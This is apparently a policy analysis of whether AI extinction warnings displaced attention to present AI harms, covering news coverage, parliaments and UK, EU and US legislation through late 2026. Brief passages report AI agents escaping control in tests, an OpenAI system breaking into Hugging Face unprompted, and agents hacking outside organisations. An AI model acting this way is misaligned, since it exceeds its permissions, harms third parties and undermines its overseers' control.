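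Right-leaning outlets in this sample covered existential risk somewhat more than left-leaning ones, at 9.1% against 6.8%. If the subject crowded out present harms, one might expect right-leaning outlets to neglect them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, examined American outlets more closely. Right-leaning outlets wrote less than left-leaning ones about economic and environmental harms (25.7% of their articles against 36.7%) but more about discrimination and toxic content (36.1% against 24.9%), often complaining that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Political preferences seem to explain both differences better than limited space for coverage does.

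Counts over time support the same conclusion. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Language of warning became three times as common in sentences about AI. Two coders also read 400 sentences about danger and found that the share describing broad or unspecified threats from AI had roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one coder's count. Mentions of particular dangers such as AI-assisted fraud grew too, and contributed even more to the alarmed tone. The average number of articles on AI rose from 132 a month to 842, so newspapers had room for both broad warnings and particular dangers.

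Opinion pages have less room, and outsiders compete for it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles on AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Of these, 31 argued mainly about short-term risks, 11 argued mainly about long-term or existential risks, and 32 were not mainly about risk. Articles on short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release. None of the politicians or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. One of the researchers had co-written an opinion piece called, in Swedish, "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so a colleague classified that one. Her team nevertheless counted nearly three times as many articles on short-term risks as on long-term ones.

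The comparisons over time all divide the period at the release of ChatGPT, four months before the first big open letter, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. Millions of people were using the product, which gave journalists reasons to write about cheating, fraud and extinction at the same time. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly suggests that ChatGPT explains both investment in AI and talk of existential risk more simply than the critics' view that the talk led to the investment. If ChatGPT also drove the coverage, a rise in coverage of present harms alongside the warnings does not show that the warnings helped, and they may still have slowed that rise.

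### What legislators talked about

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The share of speeches that touched on AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that connected AI with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches about AI and work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches during three years of public warnings about extinction, though they still made up well under 1%.

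Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so their data can't show whether legislators would have said more about jobs without the warnings. Of the proposals they recorded about AI at work, 55.2% supported adopting and investing in AI, and 21.8% supported regulating or restricting it. If anything is competing with rules for AI at work in these parliaments, it seems to be support for adopting AI.

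Other studies of legislatures show no sign of displacement either. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied debates in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland from 2014 to 2024. They found that debate surged after ChatGPT, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German research centre CAIS (not the Center for AI Safety), summarises a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who found that the Parliament's ways of talking about AI hardly changed between 2020 and 2024. That finding fits poorly with Kayser-Bril's argument that European officials changed what they meant by AI risk, although his evidence came from the Commission.

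Some legislators have heard the warnings and chosen to focus on present harms instead. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material.

Narayanan once believed in the distraction hypothesis too. When Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared, he said publicly that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He added that the hypothesis was also wrong about groups that lobby governments. In his view, people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, despite their reluctance to cooperate. His opinion carries some weight because he gave up his own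 argument, but it is an observer's impression of a few cases.

None of these studies tracks research grants or bills, where displacement is most plausible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A better test would compare what committees had scheduled before one prominent warning with what they heard afterwards. If a hearing on extinction replaced one on hiring software, the critics would have the evidence of displacement they now lack.

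### Worries that compete and worries that reinforce each other

Two concerns compete when they depend on the same limited resource. Suppose a newspaper has room for one opinion article on AI this week and receives two, one about extinction and one about police using unreliable facial recognition. The editor has to hold one back, even if she and every reader care about both. Asking people to rate their concern about each issue on a ten-point scale would not reveal this conflict.

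Worries reinforce each other when attention to one makes people more interested in the other, or when the same law would help with both. In August 2025, newspapers reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and its connection with a chatbot. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* shows that Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped at that time. Searches for "AI regulation" rose with them, after staying near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, and searches for "AI extinction" had a small peak. Search data are a crude measure of concern, but here a present harm seems to have drawn some attention to a distant one.

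The researchers hope that laws can work the same way. Outrage over a chatbot could lead legislators to require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against a model that evades its overseers. They admit that legislators might stop at something narrower. An age limit on chatbots, for example, could satisfy many parents but would do nothing about a model that escapes its test environment.

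## What governments did after the warnings of 2023 to mid-2026

Laws show, as surveys and speeches can't, whether legislators settle for an age limit on chatbots or go on to require tests of new models. Britain, the European Union and the United States had plans for AI before the pause letter of March 2023, and comparing those plans with what followed gives some idea of what the warnings changed. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT's release, elections, lobbying and competition between countries also pushed governments in various directions.

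### Britain founded an institute but passed no AI law

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government in the UK published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* on 29 March 2023, a week after the pause letter, so officials must have written most of it before the letter appeared. The plan was for light, sector-specific regulation by existing regulators. It set out five principles, including fairness and a way for people to challenge decisions, but gave them no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to take account of the principles later, "when parliamentary time allows", unless the voluntary version worked well enough. Officials already knew about existential risk, which the plan listed among the "high impact but low probability" dangers, but they intended mainly to have a central team monitor it.

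Seven months later, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction and said that when AI's biggest developers give such warnings, leaders have a responsibility to act. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, building on a taskforce that had already received £100 million. The next week he hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. It is hard to find a case in which a politician linked a warning to a new institution more directly. Sunak also hoped that leading on safety would attract jobs and investment, but he could have pursued those more easily without telling people that humanity might lose control of AI.

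Sunak also said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody can write sensible laws for something they don't yet understand. The institute could test a model if the developer gave it access, but it couldn't stop the release. The warnings had persuaded a head of government but hadn't led to any controls. This counts against some forecasters' expectation that voters and leaders will demand controls once they hear the danger, and against some critics' expectation that frightened leaders will impose too many.

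Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported a different criticism of Sunak, from experts who complained that speculative catastrophes were still getting too much attention compared with harms AI was already causing. Government spending gives their complaint some support. In February 2024 the government offered regulators £10 million to prepare for AI, a tenth of what the taskforce had received. According to Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, a House of Lords committee had found that several regulators, including those for competition and communications, had no staff dedicated to overseeing AI.

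That February, ministers also started to argue for binding duties on the few companies that build the most capable models. They wrote that countries would want such duties if AI kept improving and voluntary measures proved "incommensurate to the risk", a passage that Computer Weekly quoted. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, reports that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the "handful of companies" concerned. Once in government, Labour promised only to seek appropriate legislation, and its May 2026 programme for Parliament contained no AI bill.

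The law also didn't require regulators to apply the principles. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026), the Conservative peer Lord Harper asked why the government had given up its commitment to legislate across all sectors. Baroness Lloyd, a minister, answered that AI has a wide range of uses and that regulators understand their own fields. This is a fair reason for letting the medicines regulator deal with medical AI, but it doesn't explain why ministers dropped binding rules for a handful of companies whose models are used in every field.

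The regulators themselves have made uneven progress. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* reviews their work up to early 2026:

- The Information Commissioner's Office audited firms that sell AI recruitment tools. Some tools let employers filter candidates by protected characteristics or by a guess at their gender or ethnicity. The office made about 300 recommendations, and the firms accepted all of them.
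- Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the operator of an AI "nudification" site, which makes fake nude images of real people. The offence was a failure to check users' ages, not the images.
- The Financial Conduct Authority had taken no enforcement action over AI. Its chief executive told firms it would "not come after you every time something goes wrong".
- The medicines regulator had made no binding changes for AI in medical devices, so a chest-scan reader still came under regulations from 2002.

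A lack of money explains some of this. In Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), the chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission says its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which amounts to a 35% cut. Regulators told the same parliamentary committee that they mostly had the legal powers to deal with discrimination by AI but lacked the staff to look for it. The freeze began eleven years before the pause letter, so the warnings can't have caused it, although new money for AI went elsewhere.

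Ministers had also changed what they wanted from regulators. Sunak's plan relied on them to use their enforcement powers, whereas Labour's action plan of January 2025 encouraged them to promote AI in their fields. A year later the government asked 19 regulators to publish plans for enabling safe innovation with AI. *In UK's plan for AI-fueled growth, real progress on regulation is hard* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the regulatory aims had made the least progress of any in the action plan. The government's desire for growth explains this better than a preoccupation with extinction would.

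By 2026 ministers were reacting to incidents as well as forecasts. On 7 September, the day before Coxon's post, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), reported to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* on the summer's incidents, in which AI agents had got out of control during tests. He pointed to £115 million for biosecurity and for responding to such incidents, and to a cybersecurity bill covering services such as health and energy, but did not propose a law on AI developers. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that a month later he said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. A lawyer called this an overstatement, since copyright owners can sue a developer but training is unlikely to be a crime.

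### Europe postponed its rules for particular uses

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring, credit and medical devices, and left most others alone. General-purpose models fitted badly into this scheme because they have no single use. In December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release, national governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the law. This was more than three months before the pause letter, so the open letters can't have started this part of the law.

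The warnings may have shaped the final form of the EU's AI Act. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on extra duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than ten trillion trillion calculations. The preamble's examples of such risks include models copying themselves or departing from human intent, as well as discrimination and disinformation.

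Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that stories of catastrophe are already turning into policy. They cite von der Leyen's repetition of the extinction sentence and Bengio's appointment in 2024 to chair one of the groups drafting a code of practice. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the duties on general-purpose models. The final version, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four dangers that developers of the most capable models must always assess. This is good evidence that forecasters influenced Europe's frontier-model controls, but it doesn't show that their influence came at the expense of rules on hiring or credit.

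Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that came into force in July 2026 and delayed those rules. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval, such as the chest-scan reader, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. In the meantime, medical device law covers the scan reader, but a job applicant rejected by software can rely only on general privacy and discrimination law.

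Lawmakers' official reason for the first postponement was that the technical standards and the bodies that certify compliance were not ready. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also cites unclear governance and higher compliance costs than expected. In the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), officials also present the deal as part of an effort to make Europe more competitive. The EPP Group, the main centre-right group in the European Parliament, said in *Agreement reached* (2026) that its biggest priority had been to give companies more time and cut red tape. Businesses had complained that overlapping rules made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals, according to Kiprinform's *EU reaches tentative deal to simplify AI Act and delay high-risk rules*. Critics quoted in Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional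 deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) thought Europe was giving in to Big Tech.

None of these explanations involves extinction, but officials don't always give their real reasons, so it helps to look at what else they were changing. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), counts ten such deregulation packages since February 2025, covering farming, chemicals, cars and the safety of food and animal feed, among other things. Fear of superintelligence can't explain looser rules on animal feed, and if a single campaign to cut regulation explains all ten packages, the catastrophe forecasts add little to the explanation.

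Someone who believes the distraction hypothesis could point out that the amendment kept the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, and that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces them, gained a larger role. But companies already had a finished code to follow for those duties, while the standards for high-risk uses were still incomplete.

The AI Office oversaw the drafting of the code, and the Commission meanwhile missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which uses count as high-risk. Work on the code may have taken staff away from the guidelines. If so, concern about frontier models was one of several causes of the delay in helping job applicants. Finding out would require the office's staffing records.

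The amendment also banned nudification apps, with effect from December 2026. The Commission's draft of November 2025, which was meant to lighten the rules, contained no such ban. Over the following weeks, users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, posted large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, on the social network X. The visible harm to these victims led negotiators to agree on the ban by May 2026, about six months after the draft.

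### The turn away from safety in Paris

By early 2025 the forecasters had more official standing than ever. Bengio's panel, which grew out of a proposal by Sunak, published its first full International AI Safety Report that January. Two weeks later governments met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit. The French hosts had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title, and President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the non-binding closing declaration.

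Three days after the summit, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. Fortune (2025) noted that his talk of unleashing AI closely matched American calls that week to be less averse to risk.

In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech, which his department was dealing with through other programmes. Sunak had promised that the institute would examine everything from bias to the most extreme risks. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported objections from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies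 AI's effects on society.

This is the best example so far of officials narrowing what they mean by "AI risk", which Kayser-Bril complains about. A prime minister had founded the institute after quoting a warning about extinction, and within sixteen months it had stopped concentrating on bias. Kyle kept the forecasters' main concern, citing Bengio's report on dangers that come "from the models themselves". But he dropped bias just as the new American administration was attacking work on it as ideological. If he wanted to please Washington, he had a reason to drop it even without predictions of extinction.

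Present harms did not get more attention at the Paris summit when concern about extinction faded, contrary to what the distraction hypothesis should predict. That week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people injured by AI to sue. Governments that wanted faster growth lost interest in protecting people from either present harms or extinction.

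Vance's speech also counts against Bareis and colleagues' claim that Vance's ties to Thiel and Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. The ties are real, but Andreessen doesn't want regulators to interfere, and Vance dismissed worries about safety in one of his first big speeches abroad.

### One American order and one Senate vote

In October 2022, before the open letters, the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles on discrimination, privacy and automated decisions. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further. It required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, and it told federal agencies to deal with AI in fields such as hiring, housing and health care.

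The warnings probably influenced the reporting requirement in Biden's 2023 executive order, as did ChatGPT. Biden's deputy chief of staff also said that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. The order addressed present harms as well as imposing controls on frontier models, which is evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms.

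President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day in office, in January 2025. Republicans had campaigned against the order, saying it hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas. The revocation ended both its reporting requirement and its instructions on discrimination.

Congress passed no general law on frontier models between the pause letter and August 2026. It did pass the Take It Down Act in May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated fakes, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

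Two months later, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a measure that would have held back state AI laws for up to ten years. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* cites the vote and other signs of unease in both parties, including a federal inquiry into chatbot companions and a child safety investigation by Senate Republicans.

The forecasters deserve only part of the credit for that vote. Amodei and campaigners on existential risk had opposed the measure, but the senators who led the opposition talked mostly about children, consumers and artists. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI copies of singers' voices. The measure would have threatened that law as well as any state law on frontier models, so supporters of either kind of law had a reason to oppose it. This fits Narayanan's observation that campaigners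 on AI safety and AI ethics have often helped each other without meaning to.

Supporters of the measure tried again in late 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. An order cannot repeal a state law, so the White House still needed Congress, and it asked for legislation in its March 2026 framework. Even in the December order, Trump said a federal law should leave state rules on child safety alone.

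### California's veto and the milder laws that followed

SB 1047, the California bill with the off-switch requirement, came directly from the forecasters and their allies. It passed the State Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main objections to the bill. First, it covered models based on their training cost, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Second, it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions.

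The second objection is the usual argument for sector-specific regulation. But Newsom vetoed the forecasters' bill even though he accepted the first step of their argument, writing that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the bill did not restrict any functions. Its only test was whether a model was safe to release, and once a developer had met it, people could use the model for anything. He is right about the bill, and Newsom is right that such a test misses things such as how well a model reads chest scans. That gap is a good reason to pass another law about scans, but a poor reason to veto this one.

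Linklaters' *A delicate balance* counts 17 other AI bills that Newsom signed by the end of that September, on subjects such as deepfakes, watermarks, children, workers and misinformation. One of the state's new laws stops health insurers from letting software alone refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Critics cited by Bareis and colleagues say that bills like SB 1047 steer American debate towards speculative threats. California legislators still passed more than a dozen laws on present harms in the year they considered SB 1047, the country's most prominent bill on AI catastrophe, though nobody can tell whether they would have passed a few more without it.

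When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts on a different approach, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The experts' report of June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the state senator who had written SB 1047, used their ideas in SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

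SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. It doesn't require an off switch or proof that a model is safe before release. The campaign for regulation began with warnings of human extinction, but it led to a disclosure law with a far lower threshold. That threshold probably made the law easier to pass, because legislators could vote for it without believing that superintelligence was close.

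The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version creates a state office to oversee large developers and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

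These laws give some support to the forecasters' claim that they can get the most capable AI regulated. SB 1047 probably would not have been written without people worried about catastrophe, and SB 53 came out of its failure. The laws give less support to the claim that fear produces excessive controls, because in both states the stricter version reached the governor, who insisted on something milder.

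### Which laws on particular uses succeeded

The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted or enacted in 38 states in 2025. Only California and New York passed major laws that year on catastrophic risk from frontier models. Other measures dealt with deepfakes, chatbots, health care and governments' own use of AI. The count includes minor measures, so it overstates how much protection people gained. But it suggests that warnings about extinction still left legislators time for other issues.

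Newsom's decisions in the autumn of 2025 give a better idea of which subjects did well.

| California bill | What it would require | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers | Signed |
| SB 243 | Safeguards for users of companion chatbots, with extra ones for children | Signed |
| AB 489 | No AI products that pose as licensed health professionals | Signed |
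| AB 1064 | No companion chatbots for children if the bots could foreseeably harm them | Vetoed |
| SB 7 | Notice and human review when employers use AI to discipline or dismiss workers | Vetoed |

Newsom signed SB 53, which dealt with catastrophic risk, and vetoed SB 7, which was meant to protect workers. He said SB 7 would burden any business that used even harmless software, and employers' groups had lobbied against it. He also vetoed AB 1064 because he thought it might end up keeping children from using chatbots altogether. These vetoes don't seem to show the distraction critics fear, since the legislature found time to pass both bills in the same session as SB 53.

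Laws on AI in hiring and credit have had trouble elsewhere too. Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in such decisions in 2024, but its legislators postponed it in August 2025. Businesses had complained to them about cost and complexity, much as they had to Brussels. In Illinois, however, a law against discriminatory AI in employment has been in force since January 2026.

Laws on hiring stalled, but laws on deepfakes and chatbots mostly did not, even though they need time from many of the same committees. This suggests that extinction warnings did not use up legislators' attention. The difference more likely depends on whom the laws burden. A ban on nudification apps affects a few disreputable companies, whereas a rule on hiring software affects every employer that uses it, and many of those employers have lobbyists.

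## What happened in the United States after the warnings of September 2026

The warnings of September 2026 are the largest test so far of whether catastrophe forecasts can lead to federal law. They reached more people than earlier warnings, researchers still working at a leading AI company publicly supported them, and members of Congress faced an election eight weeks later. By early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier models. Six companies had promised President Trump that they would hire outside safety auditors, and four non-profits had asked a court to stop most of those companies from building new models.

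### The statements and the incidents before them

On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within the next decade, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years", as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

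Coxon gave a date but no probability. He was describing other people's beliefs, so his sentence would be true even if those people put the chance at 2%. Hubinger's probability was for a period that ends in 2036. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) merged the two claims and reported Coxon's as "within a decade", which is several years later than he said.

Legislators also had real incidents to react to. In July an OpenAI system had broken into the website Hugging Face on its own, and Senator Josh Hawley sent a formal inquiry about it. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents hacked outside organisations. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who chairs the House AI task force, told reporters that recent "warning shots" had been very concerning and that he feared a "Chernobyl moment" (Prior, 2026, *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings*). He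 seems to have meant the break-ins more than the forecasts, but the two came so close together that nobody can fully separate their effects.

### Three weeks of activity in Congress

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender said they were at the "concepts of a plan" stage. The House had only four working days left before the election. Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres but gave no sign of wanting a broader law on AI. Voters were already angry about data centres, so his choice suggests that House leaders cared more about issues already on voters' minds than about what researchers feared.

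Senate leaders did more. Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, was drafting a bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they were arguing again about how far it should go. Since these were old disagreements, the senators must have been negotiating for some time, so Coxon's post may have sped up the bill but didn't start it.

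The draft under discussion would have made AI companies demonstrate that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The federal blocking power, which a Republican committee chair was negotiating over in September, resembles the ban on dangerous releases that New York's governor had negotiated out of the RAISE Act nine months earlier.

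The talks then stalled. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated, and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between an election and the start of a new Congress. Earlier in the month, Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, had called AI regulation "so straightforward" compared with fixing the national debt.

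### What the bill might have cost the states

The plan to override state laws could affect sector-specific regulation more than any other part of the Senate draft. Cruz and the White House had wanted this long before September. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

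When a warning makes controls on frontier models seem urgent, supporters of pre-emption can offer federal testing for dangers like bioweapons in exchange for overriding state AI laws. A job applicant in Illinois could lose protection against discriminatory hiring software if the final text overrode state AI laws in general, but not if it overrode only state laws on frontier models, such as California's SB 53.

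Critics of the warnings worry mostly that they distract legislators, but a trade like this could damage sector-specific rules even if legislators paid full attention to both subjects. The senators reached no deal, so the damage remains hypothetical. The same bargain will probably come up again, though, because each side still wants what the other can offer.

### What the other proposals would do

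| Proposal | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Require reasonable precautions, let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Require an off switch that a person can operate | Introduced |
| Lawler–Gottheimer bill | Set standards for identifying, monitoring and cutting off AI agents | Presented in mid-September |
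| Sanders–Casar bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules | Unveiled on 23 September |
| Select committee on AI | Give one committee the job of studying AI | House Democratic leader undecided in September |

None of the bills seems to have reached a vote by early December. They will all lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

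Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, probably had their off-switch bill ready before Coxon's post, since Lieu was promoting it three days later. That week, Moran called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and wrote that AI needs to flourish.

A bill from Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards that let organisations identify every AI agent on their networks, verify where it came from, and cut it off if it behaves suspiciously. This is close to the resilience approach that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it would help against a criminal's agent as well as one that has escaped its developer.

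Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further with a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

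The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify its own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Officials can test for these abilities before anyone builds a superintelligence, which makes the ban easier to enforce. But existing models can deceive people in tests, so a loose definition could outlaw models that hospitals and offices use today. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs.

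Even some allies hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Seven weeks later, his organisation joined the lawsuit to stop new models.

### Members whom the warnings put off

The top Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring lawmakers such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican and former research scientist, complained of "a false sense of urgency" and asked why executives who fear their products don't stop work on them. Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, thought the subject was too complex for Congress to act on before the end of the year.

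Downing and Norman belong to a party whose president opposes strict rules, so they might have resisted no matter how Coxon phrased his warning. The anonymous Democrat's remark is better evidence that blunt forecasts can backfire, because that member agreed that Congress needed "a better handle" on AI. But it is only one remark, and dozens of the member's colleagues reacted the opposite way.

The same Democrat supported a select committee on AI, which Senator Ruben Gallego had proposed and Lieu had suggested privately to House leaders. People worried about distraction could welcome such a committee, since committees on subjects like labour or health could spend staff time on their own bills instead of learning about AI. But a labour committee that knows little about AI will struggle to write good rules for hiring software. Some members also feared that the new committee would intrude on existing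 ones.

### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. According to Bracy, in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*, they will chair the committees from January and can subpoena documents and testimony. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, most likely to its top Democrat, who published a framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. At the drafting stage, Democrats were evidently able to work on both catastrophic risks and compensation for injured people.

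It is less certain that the incoming Democrats will spend much time on AI. In September Representative Joe Morelle of New York said it should be one of the next Congress's top priorities, and *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the party as preparing many rules for the technology industry. But *Democratic leaders outline agenda after sweeping Congress in midterms* (Reed and Freeman, 2026) reports that the day after the election, party leaders named high costs, corruption and Trump's nominees. Their priorities resemble those of voters in the polls, many of whom believed in the danger from AI but few of whom ranked it among their most important issues.

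Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Any federal AI law in 2027 will therefore need either his consent or the votes of many Republicans. He wants federal law to pre-empt state AI laws, and may ask for that in return for his consent.

### From "hoax" to auditors

Trump at first dismissed the warnings. On 10 September he said he had no concerns about AI ending humanity. On 14 September he called the threat "a HOAX" on social media and wrote that the only guardrail America needed was a strong and smart president. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the warnings as little more than fear of data centres and change. At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

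A week later, Trump brought leaders of the largest AI companies to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. They also promised to work to keep their AI from hacking systems or gaining access in unintended ways, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports.

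The accord is one page long and unenforceable. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Dario Amodei said it was just "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility. Casar had complained a week earlier that no other industry gets to set its safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order that binds federal agencies, but it only tells them to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

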